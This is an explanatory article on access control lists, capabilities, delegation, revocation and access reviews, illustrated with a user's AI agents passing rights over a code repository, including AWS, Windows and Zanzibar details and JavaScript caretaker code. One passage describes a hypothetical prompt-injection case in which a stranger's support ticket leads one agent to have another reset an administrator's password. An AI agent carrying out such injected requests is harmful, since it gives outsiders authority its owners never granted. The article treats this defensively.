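# Revoking and reviewing authority under capabilities and access control lists, for software and AI agents

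## Who holds authority and how it is taken back: the basic terms

Access control is the part of computer security that governs which people and programs may use which resources, for example by reading a file, changing a database record, restarting a server or calling a paid service. Operating systems, websites, company networks and cloud platforms all have some form of it. The people who run these systems regularly need to find out who can use a given resource, and to take access away when an employee leaves, a password leaks or a program misbehaves.

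Most systems control access with one of two designs. An access control list (ACL) is attached to a resource and specifies who may do what to it. A capability is an unforgeable reference or token that identifies a resource and permits its use. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) explains the difference with a word processor. Under an ACL, the program sends the operating system a file name, and the system checks whether the user may write to that file. Under a capability design, the user picks a document and the system gives the program an open handle to that document only. The handle is the capability, and the program can pass it on.

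Passing authority on is convenient, but makes it harder to review who has access and to revoke it. Gligor (1979), in *Review and Revocation of Access Privileges Distributed Through Capabilities*, treated these as the two problems of any system that hands out long-term access this way.

### The access matrix

The usual way to compare the two designs is a table that Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, called the access matrix. Each row stands for a domain, meaning a context with its own powers, such as a user's session or a running program. Each column stands for an object that needs protection. The cell where they meet holds the kinds of access that the domain has to the object, such as "read", "write" or "owner". Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, give a small example with three users and three files:

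| | Account file | One user's file, `foo` | Message of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | read | write | none |
| Bob | read | none | read |
| Carol | read | write | read |

In a real system most cells are empty, so storing the whole table would waste space. Designers instead store it by column or by row. An ACL is one column, stored with the object. For example, the ACL for `foo` gives Alice and Carol write access. A capability list is one row, stored with the domain. Bob's contains read capabilities for the account file and the message of the day.

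With ACLs, an administrator can learn who can read the message of the day by opening a single list, which names Bob and Carol. To learn everything that Bob can reach, the administrator has to open the list of every file on the machine. With capability lists, a single row shows everything that Bob can reach, but finding everybody who can reach `foo` means looking through every row.

ACLs and capabilities have different rules for changing the access matrix. Many textbooks have taught the two designs as the same information in a different order, and Miller and colleagues object that a static picture of the matrix leaves those rules out. Suppose Bob now needs to write to `foo`. Under an ACL, somebody with the power to edit the list for `foo` adds Bob's name, and the next person who reads the list sees it. Under capabilities, Alice already holds a write capability for `foo`. If she also holds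 a capability that lets her send messages to Bob, she can send him the write capability in a message, and he can then write to the file. Nobody has edited a list at `foo`, and its owner need not have heard of Bob.

Miller and colleagues draw the difference with arrows that point from the resource to its permitted users in an ACL, and from the holder to the resource in a capability system. A file in a capability system therefore has nothing attached to it that leads back to its holders, and finding them all (the file's column in the access matrix) requires a search. Holders can copy capabilities and store them inside other objects, so *Improving security and performance for capability systems* (Karger, 1988) concludes that even on a small machine the search would cover the entire file system. Karger judged the search "totally impractical" across a network, where copies may be on other people's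 computers.

An ACL's column is easy to read, but the list has to name its subjects, so whoever maintains it must keep up with who exists. That is practical for human users, who change slowly, but not for running programs. A person maintaining a list would struggle to keep up with a program that starts a dozen short-lived helpers in a minute. Miller and colleagues knew of no ACL system that treated each running process as a separate subject. ACL systems instead group processes under user accounts, so a program that Ana starts can do anything Ana can do. Phone operating systems narrow the gap by giving each app its own identity, as Habitat Chronicles notes, though an app is still a much coarser unit than one running copy of it.

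### Permission, authority and delegation

A principal is a person, program or agent that receives access or that answers for an action. A permission is a right recorded directly for a principal in a list, a policy or a token. Authority is wider: it covers everything a principal can cause to happen, including through others who act for it. (Miller and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a subject's ability to access a resource.)

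Removing a name from an access control list (ACL) removes a permission, but it may leave the person with authority over the file through a program that acts for them. Norm Hardy described a case at a computing company where he worked, and Habitat Chronicles retells it. The company sold time on shared machines and offered its customers a FORTRAN compiler. The compiler had permission to write to the system's accounting file, because each run had to add a charge there. One customer, who had no permission to write to that file, named it as the place for the compiler's output. The system checked that the compiler could write to the file and let it overwrite the billing records. No customer was on the file's ACL, but customers had authority over the file through the compiler.

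Delegation is passing some of one's authority to another principal. Zhang and Ahn (2003) describe its purpose as getting a job done by sending it to someone else, such as a subordinate. When the recipient delegates again, the grants form a delegation chain from the original owner to the current holder.

Attenuation is narrowing authority before or while passing it on, for example by granting read access instead of read and write, or access to one folder instead of a whole disk. Lampson's matrix already had a version of this, in which each access right in a cell carries a "copy flag". A domain can copy a right to another domain only if the flag is on, and it can switch the flag off in the copy so that the recipient can use the right but not pass it on. Lampson wanted the flag because a half-debugged program might otherwise give away access to everything it had received. But as the compiler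 story shows, a recipient that cannot copy its right can still use it to carry out requests from others, which gives them authority without the permission itself.

An access review is a periodic check of who has access and whether they still need it. In the matrix, this means reading a column. Real columns often name groups and roles, so the reviewer has to work out each principal's effective permissions, which are what it may do once all the lists, groups, roles and denials are combined. Revocation is withdrawing authority before it would otherwise end.

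### Ana's repository

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks the next step towards a goal. A tool call is the agent's request for other software to do something, such as open a file or query a website. An agent credential is the key or token the agent sends with a tool call to show that it has permission.

Ana owns a code repository, which holds a program's source files and their history. She runs a planner agent that splits large jobs into small ones, and she gives it read and write access to the repository, along with the right to pass that access on. The planner hires a worker agent to tidy the files in one folder and attenuates the grant, so the worker can read and write only in that folder. The worker then calls a formatting service run by another company and passes it access to the files that need formatting. This creates a chain from Ana to the planner to the worker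 to the formatting service. Ana also has a release agent, which prepares new versions of the software for publication. If the release agent hires the same worker for a job in that folder, the worker holds access to the folder from two sources.

Suppose Ana finds a line in her code that nobody should have written. If the repository has an ACL with a separate entry for each agent, she can look up which agents have access. If the agents pass capabilities or tokens among themselves, she knows about the planner and the release agent, which she set up, but she may not know that a formatting company can also write to her files. Karger likewise notes that an owner may not know about the third holder in a chain of capabilities. Ana wants to stop the access, which could mean several different things.

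### How revocations differ

In 1971, Lampson called it unresolved whether an object's owner should be able to take back access to it. His basic rules let a domain remove rights from another domain that it controls, and let an owner add rights to an object but not remove them. He noted that most systems did let owners remove rights, and supplied an optional rule that allowed it.

In *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems* (1974), Redell considered revocation for a "computer utility", a large shared machine on which strangers would rent programs and data to one another and sometimes sublet them. Trust in such a market changes as people join and leave companies and renters stop paying. Redell wanted holders to be able to pass privileges on freely and grantors to be able to take them back later, and he saw that these two goals conflict. The same year, he and his adviser, R. S.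 Fabry, published a scheme for revoking capabilities selectively, and much of the vocabulary for comparing revocations comes from their work.

**Immediate or delayed.** Karger describes a long-running dispute among operating system designers over whether revocation should be immediate or delayed. Immediate revocation interrupts whoever is using the object. Delayed revocation lets current users finish and applies the change only to those who open the object afterwards. Immediate revocation gets an intruder out sooner, but every application then needs code to handle suddenly losing its data halfway through. When Karger wrote, Multics was one of very few operating systems that had implemented immediate revocation. In Ana's case, immediate revocation could leave the worker with half a folder rewritten, and delayed revocation could let it continue writing for as long as it keeps its session open.

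**Revoking one holder or all.** Ana may want to revoke the planner's access but keep the release agent's. On an ACL, she deletes the planner's entry. With capabilities, she has to prepare when she makes the grants. Miller and colleagues reject the common claim that capabilities cannot be revoked, since a grantor can hand out a stand-in and switch it off later. But if both agents received the same stand-in, switching it off cuts off both. As Karger points out, revoking them separately requires giving each agent its own stand-in.

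Revocation can be **partial or total**. Ana might take away only the planner's power to write and let it keep reading while she investigates. With an access control list, this takes a small edit. With plain capabilities, sending the planner a new read-only capability doesn't stop it from writing, because the old one still works.

**Revoking onward delegates' access.** When the planner loses access, whether the worker it delegated to should lose it too depends on the reason. *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, 2014) contrasts two employees. One moves to another post, and the colleagues she gave access to should keep it. The other has abused his rights, so the person who trusted him has good reason to distrust everyone he gave access to.

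Cramer and colleagues build on a classification that Hagström and colleagues published in 2001 after studying revocation in database systems. Its first dimension is propagation, whether principals further down the chain also lose their authority. The underlying model records each grant as a link from one principal to another and marks whether the recipient may delegate further. A principal may delegate only while an unbroken chain of links, each with the right to delegate, connects it to the source of authority, Ana in the example. In a global revocation, the system deletes Ana's grant to the planner, then repeatedly deletes grants made by principals that have lost their chain to Ana, until no such grants remain. In a local revocation, it deletes Ana's grant to the planner and the planner's grant to the worker, then reissues the worker's grant in Ana's name. The worker keeps its authority,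 and its grant to the formatting service stands.

Local revocation needs a record of who granted what to whom, and the model assumes that a complete one exists. If the planner passed the worker a token without telling anyone, nobody else knows of the grant, so nobody can reissue it. When nobody plans ahead, the two designs therefore tend to err in opposite directions. Deleting the planner's entry from an ordinary ACL leaves the worker's entry in place, which risks under-revocation, meaning that access remains when it should have been removed. Switching off a stand-in through which the planner and everyone after it reach the repository cuts them all off, which risks over-revocation, meaning that access is removed when it should have stayed.

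**One source or every source.** The second dimension, which Hagström and colleagues call dominance, matters when a principal has access from more than one grantor. Suppose Ana had also given the worker access directly and now withdraws it. A weak revocation deletes only her own grant and leaves those from the planner and the release agent. A strong revocation deletes all three, because both agents' authority to delegate comes only from her. If the planner revoked the worker's access, even a strong revocation would leave the release agent's grant in place, because the release agent has a chain to Ana that does not pass through the planner.

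**Temporary or permanent.** The third dimension is resilience. A system can delete a grant, or leave it in place and add a negative grant that makes it inactive. Removing the negative grant later restores the old state, which suits an owner who suspects an agent but has not yet proved anything. Hagström and colleagues left open whether a negative grant should override positive grants from other people. Cramer and colleagues assume it does not, so if the planner blocks the worker, the release agent's grant keeps working. Ana could reasonably want the negative grant to override the others while she investigates.

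Three dimensions with two options each give eight revocation schemes. *Delegation Management Modeling in a Security Policy based Environment* (2013) drops negative grants and adds other distinctions, including whether a revocation affects one recipient of a delegation or all of them, and what triggers it. The trigger can be the grantor's decision or the grantor's loss of the permission it passed on. In the second case, the revocation must happen automatically.

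## Listing who can reach a resource: effective permissions and access reviews

Before Ana can choose among these revocations, she has to know who can write to her repository. An ACL gives her one place to look, but in a large company, lists kept elsewhere can override it. Systems calculate effective permissions in different ways, and each method can mislead a reviewer in its own way.

### Nested groups and deny entries in Windows

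Windows stores an ACL with each file and folder. Each access control entry (ACE) in it allows or denies certain rights to one user or one group. When someone logs on, Windows builds an access token, which is an internal record of that user's identifier and groups and has nothing to do with the tokens that agents send with tool calls. As Microsoft's *How AccessCheck Works* explains, Windows compares the token with the entries one after another when a program tries to open the file. Microsoft's *Why does canonical order for ACEs put deny ACEs ahead* (2007) gives the procedure:

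1. Start with the set of rights that the program wants.
2. Go through the entries that apply to the user, in order. If a deny entry covers a right that is still in the set, refuse the whole request.
3. If an allow entry applies, remove the rights it grants from the set.
4. After the last entry, grant the request only if the set is empty.

Suppose Ana keeps a copy of her code in a Windows folder that has an access control list with two entries. The first denies write access to the group Contractors, and the second allows read and write access to the group Developers. Bob belongs to Contractors and to Web Team, and Web Team is itself a member of Developers, so his token contains all three groups. If Bob's editor requests read and write access, the first entry denies write access, so Windows refuses the whole request. If it requests only read access, the first entry doesn't apply and the second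 grants the request. Bob can therefore read the folder but not write to it, although no entry names him or grants read access alone.

If the two entries are swapped, the allow entry removes both rights from the set before Windows reaches the deny entry, so Bob can write. Microsoft uses this effect to explain why Windows tools conventionally put deny entries first. Windows already refuses any right that no entry grants, so a deny entry placed after all the allow entries could never change a result. The article also notes that graphical editors for these lists typically don't show the order, so a reviewer using one can't tell whether Bob can write.

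Under the convention, an entry set directly on a file can also override a denial inherited from its folder. According to *How the System Uses ACLs*, Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 put all entries set directly on a file ahead of those it inherits. If Ana denies write access to Contractors on the top folder, and a colleague allows it directly on one file, the colleague's entry comes first and contractors can write to that file. A missing list is also a risk, because a file with no list is open to everyone, whereas a file with an empty list is closed to everyone, as Microsoft's *DACLs and ACEs* explains.

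Two programs run by the same person can have different access to a resource. If a program runs with a restricted token, Windows checks the access control list twice, once with the user's normal identifiers and once with the restricted ones, and refuses access if either check fails. Microsoft's *Access Checks, part 2* also describes "deny-only" groups, which count when an entry denies access but not when an entry grants it.

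To list everyone who can write to the folder, Ana would have to run this procedure for every account in the company, with that account's groups. The folder's ACL doesn't list group members, and other people may manage the memberships. Whoever runs Web Team can give a new member access to Ana's folder without changing the folder or telling her.

### Cloud requests that several policies must allow

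Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud platform, spreads access rules over several kinds of policy, which administrators attach in different places. Only two kinds grant permissions, and the others limit them.

| Policy | Where administrators attach it | Effect of an allow statement |
|---|---|---|
| Identity-based | A user, group or role | Grants access |
| Resource-based | The resource, such as a storage bucket | Grants access, including to other accounts |
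| Permissions boundary | A user or role | Sets a ceiling for that user or role |
| Service control policy | An organisation's accounts | Sets a ceiling for the principals in them |
| Resource control policy | An organisation's accounts | Sets a ceiling on access to the resources in them |
| Session policy | One temporary session | Sets a ceiling for that session |

A role is an identity that a person or program takes on temporarily, and each use of it creates a session. AWS refuses every request by default, except those from the account's root user. If any applicable policy contains a matching deny statement, the refusal is final (AWS, 2025). Otherwise, AWS looks for allow statements. Within one account, a principal gets the permissions allowed by either identity-based or resource-based policies, but only those that the ceilings also allow, according to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*.

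In symbols, let I be the actions that the identity-based policies allow and R those that the resource-based policy allows. Let L be the actions within the permissions boundary and session policy, O the actions within the organisation's control policies, and D the actions that any policy explicitly denies. For a resource policy that names a role, the effective permissions are

((I ∪ R) ∩ L ∩ O) − D

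For a resource policy that directly names a user or a session, the bracket moves:

((I ∩ L) ∪ R) ∩ O − D

The second formula follows from an exception in AWS's documentation. A grant made directly to a user or session on the resource itself is not limited by the ceilings in L, but O and any explicit deny still apply.

Suppose Ana's release agent runs as an AWS user whose identity-based policy allows reads and writes but whose permissions boundary allows only reads. The agent can only read. If someone then adds a line to the storage bucket's policy that lets this user write, the agent can write even though its boundary still allows only reads. If the agent had run under a role and the new line had named that role, the boundary would still have blocked writes. A reviewer who checks only the boundary would therefore miss the user's write access.

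Access between companies requires permission from both sides. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a role called Ace in account 111 that tries to read a bucket in account 222. AWS refuses if the bucket's policy allows account 111 but nobody in that account has given Ace permission, or if Ace has permission in its own account but the bucket has no policy. With both in place, Ace can read the bucket, even though the bucket's policy mentions only the account. This lets the bucket's owner share with a partner company without keeping track of its staff. But the owner's policy, even when complete and accurate, doesn't name the people and programs that can read the bucket, and the administrator of account 111 can add more at any time.

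These rules are hard to follow, even for specialists at AWS. Barnett and colleagues, who worked there, wrote a program that worked exactly as AWS's public documentation described. They ran it on about 1,500 combinations of policies and requests, alongside their mathematical model and the real engine. The model matched the engine every time, but the program missed two unusual combinations, and AWS changed the documentation as a result.

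### Zanzibar: access as a graph of relationships

Google's Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube and other services keep their access lists in one shared system. Google described it in 2019, when Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, in *Zanzibar*, reported that it held more than two trillion entries. Each entry is a relation tuple of the form `object#relation@user`, where the "user" can also be a set, such as the members of a group. With names in place of Zanzibar's numeric identifiers, Ana's repository might have these tuples:

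- `repo:site#editor@group:tools#member` makes every member of the group "tools" an editor.
- `group:tools#member@group:agents#member` makes every member of "agents" a member of "tools".
- `group:agents#member@planner` puts the planner in "agents".

The service that uses Zanzibar can also set general rules, for instance that every editor of a repository is a viewer. Zanzibar then answers a Check request, such as whether the planner is a viewer of the repository, by following the tuples. In the basic case, leaving the general rules aside, the definition is recursive:

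CHECK(U, S) is true if a tuple S@U exists, or if a tuple S@U′ exists where U′ is itself a set and CHECK(U, U′) is true.

Under the rule, the planner can view the repository if it is an editor. The repository's editors include the members of "tools", which include the members of "agents", which include the planner, so it can.

The service can list access in two ways, which can give very different results. Read returns the stored tuples. If Ana's repository has no tuple with the relation "viewer", a Read for viewers returns nothing, even though the planner can view everything. Expand also follows the general rules, and returns a tree of unions, intersections and exclusions whose leaves are users or further sets. In Ana's case, one leaf would be the members of "tools", and a reviewer would still have to expand that group to find the planner. During a week in December 2018, Google's services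 sent up to 8.2 million Reads and 760,000 Expands a second.

Long chains of groups make Check slow, so Zanzibar flattens some of them in advance with an index called Leopard. The index stores the set of all groups beneath each group and the set of groups that each user belongs to directly. A user is in a group, at any depth, if the user's set and the group's set overlap. But when somebody edits a group, one change to a tuple can produce tens of thousands of changes to the index.

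Google's Zanzibar copies the tuples to data centres around the world, and a copy can be slightly out of date. A server may therefore apply an old access list to new content, which Pang and colleagues call the "new enemy" problem. For example, Alice removes Bob from a document's list and then asks Charlie to add something confidential. If the server that handles Bob's next request has an old copy of the list, Bob can read the new text. The removal and the edit may happen in different systems, so Zanzibar may not receive both events.

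Zanzibar solves this with a small token called a zookie. When Charlie saves his change, the document service has Zanzibar check his permission against the latest lists. Zanzibar returns a zookie containing the current time, and the service stores it with the new text. Whenever anyone asks to read that text, the service sends the zookie to Zanzibar, which must use lists at least as recent as that time, so they include Bob's removal. Most requests are for text more than a few seconds old, and a nearby copy of the lists is recent enough for those, so Zanzibar rarely has to consult a distant data centre.

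This guarantee is narrower than instant revocation. If Ana removes the planner, its next write fails because the check uses the latest lists. For a short time, the planner may still be able to read a file that hasn't changed since its removal, because that check can use an older copy of the lists. It sees only content it could have read before. The protection depends on each service storing the zookies and sending them back.

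### Questions about every possible request

Check tests one user's access at a time. Ana's employer is more likely to ask whether anyone outside the company can read a resource, and testing outsiders one by one can't settle that because their possible number is unlimited. Zelkova, a tool AWS built for its own policies, turns the question into a logic problem.

In *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, Backes, Bolignano and colleagues translate a policy into a formula whose variables are the principal, the action and the resource. The formula is true for exactly those requests that match some allow statement and no deny statement. They then write the requirement as a second policy, for example one that lets only company accounts read. A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a program that searches for values that make a formula true, looks for a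 request that the real policy allows and the second policy does not. It either finds one, which shows the administrator what is wrong, or proves that none exists, which in this example means that no outsider can read.

Their example compares two policies for a university course. The first lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. The second lets everybody read everything in the course folder, but denies students the answers. Zelkova can prove that the second policy allows everything the first does. The second also allows more than the first, because it lets students open the class roster and lets any stranger on the internet read the answers. Its author presumably forgot that "everybody" includes people who are not on the course.

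Wildcards in resource names make the problem PSPACE-complete, which means no known algorithm is fast in every case. Real policies turned out to be much easier, and Backes and colleagues report that 99% of questions took less than 160 milliseconds. A person still has to decide what the question means, such as how many internet addresses a policy can allow before it counts as public. *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) explains that Zelkova uses a threshold on the number of addresses.

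Zelkova analyzes one policy at a time, which is not enough in Ace's case. The bucket's policy allows account 111, so on its own it does not match a request from Ace. Barnett and colleagues therefore built a second tool that evaluates the bucket's policy twice, once with Ace as the principal and once with the account, and combines the results as the real engine does. An Amazon security team uses it to find every principal that could reach especially sensitive customer data. In a sample of a million requests, half finished within 182 milliseconds.

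AWS customers gained a similar listing in June 2025, when AWS (2025) extended its Access Analyzer product to report every user and role in an organisation that can reach chosen storage buckets and databases. The product had previously concentrated on outsiders. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* describes a "zone of trust" around an account or organisation, and the external-access check does not report anyone inside it, so a company's own agent would not have appeared. The newer check reruns daily, which suits staff accounts better than helper agents that exist for ten minutes. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* explains that the product does not report AWS's own service principals, and that when it can't tell whether an outsider has access, it reports that they do.

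Outside AWS the picture is thinner. *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach* (2025) found little published analysis of access policies on Microsoft's rival cloud, Azure.

AWS designed Cedar, an open-source policy language for use in other companies' applications, with features that a solver can handle. Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does. *Cedar* (2024) describes a translation into logic that is sound and complete, so a proof of "no such request" is reliable and any counterexample is real. In 2025 AWS released analysis tools that developers can run before a change goes live to check whether it grants new access or leaves an existing policy with no effect. Cedar ignores a policy that produces an error while it runs, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), so a mistake in a "forbid" policy can let through requests it was meant to block.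 Cedar includes a validator to catch such mistakes earlier.

The translation into logic can itself contain mistakes. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, warns that a subtle one can silently make an analysis wrong, and offers a framework for proving each new analysis correct. Correct analysis matters more as fewer people write policies by hand. AWS describes a system in which an administrator explains in ordinary language which tools an agent may call, a language model drafts the Cedar policies, and the solver checks them. The solver can show that a draft contradicts itself or allows nothing, but it can't show whether the draft matches what the administrator meant.

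### Who could gain access later

All of these tools analyse the current policies. Ana might also want to know whether some agent could ever end up with write access after her agents spend a month creating helpers and passing rights along. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied this question, now known as the safety question, in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976).

"Protection in Operating Systems" (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) starts from Lampson's access matrix and adds a fixed set of commands. A command tests whether certain rights are present in certain cells, and if they are, it adds or deletes rights or creates or destroys subjects and objects. The paper proves that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every system, whether some sequence of its commands could take a given starting matrix and put a particular right into a cell that did not have it.

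The proof makes the matrix simulate a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each square of the tape becomes a subject, and the symbol on it becomes a right that the subject holds over itself. The machine's current state becomes another such right, held by the subject for the square being read. Each subject "owns" the next, which keeps the squares in order. Each step of the machine becomes a command that swaps a few rights, and when the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new subject. The right that stands for the machine's final state appears in the matrix only if the machine eventually stops. Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can predict this for all machines, so none can settle the safety question either.

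The undecidability result applies to the whole class of systems, and particular systems can be easy to analyse. Much of the difficulty comes from letting commands create subjects and objects without limit. If no command can create anything, the matrix has finitely many possible states, and a computer can in principle check them all. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman also showed that the question is decidable if each command makes only a single change. That restriction is severe, because such a system cannot create a file and make its creator the owner in a single command.

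In the take-grant model, which Lipton and Snyder analysed in 1977, anyone can create new objects or drop rights, but the rules for passing rights are fixed. The model is a graph whose arrows show who holds which rights over what. If the worker has the "take" right over the planner, it can take any right the planner holds. If the planner has the "grant" right over the worker, it can give the worker any right of its own. Because the rules are fixed, an algorithm can decide, in time proportional to the size of the graph, whether one party could ever obtain a given right.

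An agent can often gain a right even when it has no right over the agent that holds it. Suppose the planner can write to the repository and has the take right over the worker, but the worker has no right over the planner. The worker creates an empty mailbox over which it holds both take and grant. The planner takes the grant right over the mailbox from the worker and uses it to give the mailbox a copy of the planner's right to write to the repository. The worker then takes that right from the mailbox. In general, a right can pass in either direction along any chain of take and grant rights between active parties, if everyone along the chain cooperates. Cooperation is a plausible assumption for agents that follow instructions hidden in their input, but a test based on that assumption will also flag many transfers that nobody would make.

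### When a correct list misleads

Even a perfect list of effective permissions can omit somebody who can change Ana's files, because a listed program can act for an unlisted party. The customers of the FORTRAN compiler reached the billing records this way, and the same can happen with agents. Itamar Apelblat, chief executive of the security company Token Security, describes a hypothetical customer-support system in Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*. One agent reads incoming tickets and another can reset passwords. A stranger sends a ticket claiming to be locked out of an administrator's account. The first agent extracts the account number and passes on a request for a reset, and the second carries it out. Each agent stays within its permissions. A solver that analysed every policy in the company would correctly report that only the second agent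 can reset passwords, so the stranger would not appear on the list.

An access review can miss a stranger who influences a listed agent, because access policies seldom record who can influence each agent. Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, that tests of agents should examine the unauthorised effects that remain possible as well as the agents' observed behaviour. For connected devices, *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (2026) checks whether the operations that a policy permits to two parties would let them communicate, which analysing each party's requests separately would not reveal. Extending this check to language models is harder, because any text an agent reads might change its next action.

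The opposite problem arises when several parties share one entry. If Ana starts the planner under her own account, the repository's list contains only Ana. Similarly, when a program impersonates a user on Windows, the system checks the user's token instead of the program's own. A reviewer will rightly approve Ana's entry, but this also approves the planner and everything it passes her credentials to. The planner has no entry for Ana to delete, and deleting her own would lock her out. Giving agents separate accounts solves this and lets logs show which agent acted, but it also creates more entries to review.

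### What people do in access reviews

In an access review, someone checks the list and decides who should stay on it. In many companies this is a manager with a spreadsheet, and there is much less research on how well managers do this than on solvers. For *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) interviewed people involved in such reviews, who complained of too many permissions, technical descriptions that managers could not understand, and mistakes. The researchers then designed a review screen that showed each person's job and access history, and compared it with two commercial products. People worked faster with the new screen in five of seven scenarios, but were more accurate in only one and less accurate in another. The test participants did not know the employees they were judging, so the results may not hold for managers who do.

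A list of permissions does not show whether anyone needs them, but usage logs provide some evidence. Microsoft's 2023 *State of Cloud Permissions Risks* reported that identities on the major cloud platforms used only 1% of the permissions they held. Microsoft sold a product for trimming permissions at the time, so it had an interest in a low figure. A large gap is still plausible, because administrators grant a broad set of actions to get something working and have little reason to narrow it later.

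Some tools use logs to compare the actions a policy allows with those the principal has performed over some period, then suggest a smaller policy. AWS calls its version "guided revocation". This works well for access nobody has used in months. It can also remove a permission that someone needs once a year, for the annual accounts or to restore a backup, and the owner may not find out until an emergency. Comparing over a longer period makes this less likely.

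Agents seem to be adding to unused access. Token Security reported in 2026 that 65.4% of the agentic chatbots it examined had never been used but still held working credentials. It also reported that 51% of these chatbots' external actions relied on keys written directly into their configuration. The company sells protection against this problem, and the organisations it studied may not be typical. Apelblat attributes the problem to business staff creating many of these agents outside the normal review process, so that it is not obvious who should confirm their access.

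A usage log would reveal those idle chatbots, but it would help little with Ana's planner, which writes to the repository all day. A tool that trims unused permissions would recommend keeping the planner's write access because it is heavily used, even if the planner were inserting bugs.

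## Revocable forwarders: the caretaker pattern

If Ana gave the planner a capability instead of an ACL entry, she can't remove it from the planner's program. Chander, Mitchell and Dean concluded in *A State-Transition Model of Trust Management and Access Control* (2001) that when a system treats capabilities as unforgeable references, "delegation is trivial, and revocation is infeasible". Miller and colleagues quote that line as an example of what they call the Irrevocability Myth.

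Once a program holds a capability, nobody else can remove it, not even whoever created the resource, and the capability alone is enough to use the resource. But Ana can instead give the planner a capability to a small object, usually called a caretaker, that passes requests on to the repository until she switches it off. After that, the planner still holds the capability she gave it, but its requests no longer reach the repository.

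Chander and colleagues are still right about a grantor who hands out a direct reference, because she can't slip a caretaker in afterwards.

### A caretaker for the planner

In JavaScript, a caretaker for the repository takes about ten lines:

```js
function makeCaretaker(target) {
  let current = target;
  const forwarder = Object.freeze({
    read(path)        { return current.read(path); },
    write(path, text) { return current.write(path, text); }
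  });
  const revoke = () => { current = null; };
  return { forwarder, revoke };
}
```

Ana calls `makeCaretaker(repo)`, and the function works as follows:

1. It creates a private variable, `current`, that refers to the repository. Code outside the function can't read or change this variable.
2. It creates the forwarder, whose two methods pass their arguments to the repository and return the answer. `Object.freeze` stops anyone who holds the forwarder from replacing those methods.
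3. It creates `revoke`, which makes `current` refer to nothing.
4. It returns both. Ana gives the forwarder to the planner and keeps `revoke`.

When the planner delegates to the worker, it passes on the forwarder because it has no other reference to the repository. Once Ana calls `revoke()`, the next read or write by either agent fails with an error. She doesn't have to find the worker or even know that it exists.

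Ana can also give `revoke` to another party, such as a monitoring program, which could then stop the planner but couldn't read the repository or affect the release agent. This is harder to arrange with ACLs. In the ACL systems that Miller and colleagues knew, the power to change one permission generally came with the power to edit the whole list, so a monitor that could remove the planner from the list could also add itself.

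The caretaker controls only the requests that pass through it. If the planner runs as an ordinary program under Ana's account, it can probably open the repository's files on disk, and calling `revoke()` won't prevent that.

### Redell's links and JavaScript's proxies

Miller and colleagues credit the method to Redell, who in 1974 was already calling the caretaker a standard "escape hatch" in protection systems. He pointed out that as the grantor's trust fell, she could also replace the capability inside the caretaker with a weaker one. In the code above, a new function could point `current` at a read-only version of the repository. Another could point it back at the full repository, so Ana could suspend the planner while she investigates.

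Redell saw two problems. Every access needed an extra call to the caretaker, which could take much longer than the access itself when the resource was a block of memory. The holder also received a capability of the wrong type. A program that expected a block of memory got something it had to call, so its code depended on whether it was using a caretaker.

His answer was to replace the running caretaker with a passive link. The grantor creates a tiny memory segment, puts a copy of her capability in it, reduces the copy's rights if she wishes, and hands out an "indirect" capability for the segment. When the holder uses the indirect capability, the system follows the link and performs the operation on the real object, but the holder never gets the capability stored in the link. The grantor can later reduce the rights in the link or destroy it. Any holder can pass access on through another link,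 and each grantor in the chain can revoke the access that passes through its own link.

JavaScript's designers dealt with the wrong-type problem by adding proxies, which Van Cutsem and Miller (2012) describe in *On the design of the ECMAScript Reflection API* as virtual objects that behave like regular ones. Code that expects a repository can use a proxy for one without changes. But the design at that time had no way to revoke a proxy. Bruant (2012) complained in *On revoking access to the target of a proxy* that buggy or malicious code could keep the object behind a proxy in memory just by holding on to the proxy.

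JavaScript now has a built-in function, `Proxy.revocable`, that returns a proxy and a function that revokes it. According to MDN's reference page *Proxy.revocable()*, a revoked proxy throws an error when code tries to read, change or delete its properties, and nobody can switch it back on. Revocation also detaches the object behind the proxy, so JavaScript can free the object's memory if nothing else uses it.

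### Why copied keys are different

People often explain capabilities as keys that anyone can copy and hand to friends, and Miller and colleagues think this picture helped spread the myth that capabilities can't be revoked. In the key picture, people hold keys and doors have locks, but a door can't hold a key. A caretaker has to act as both door and key holder. The planner sends it requests, as it would to a resource, and the caretaker uses its own capability to reach the repository. A revocable forwarder can be built only in a system that allows this, a property Miller and colleagues call composability of authorities. They argue that Chander and colleagues actually analysed the key model, in which capabilities can't be revoked, and left out the object references that most capability systems use.

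Suppose Ana pastes the repository's access key into the planner's settings, and the planner sends a copy to the worker. The repository accepts the key from anyone who sends it, so the worker can access the files directly. Ana can cut off the worker by changing the key, but this also locks out the release agent if it uses the same one. Redell described an equivalent for capabilities, in which the owner changes an object's internal identifier to invalidate every outstanding capability for it.

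A server can act as the missing intermediary. It keeps the real key and gives the planner a different token, which only the server accepts. Miller and colleagues thought something similar was possible for SPKI, a system of signed certificates, but they had never heard of anyone doing it and weren't sure it was practical. Karp, who was helping an industry group choose a way for AI agents to delegate permissions, is more confident. In *Comparing capability systems* (2026), he considers caretakers an option for any capability system, including those built on tokens. This approach requires somebody to run the server and make sure the real key never leaves it.

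### A list of caretakers

If Ana gives each agent its own caretaker, she can keep the off switches in a table:

```js
const grants = new Map();
function grant(name, target) {
  if (grants.has(name)) throw new Error("already granted");
  const { forwarder, revoke } = makeCaretaker(target);
  grants.set(name, { revoke, since: new Date() });
  return forwarder;
}
```

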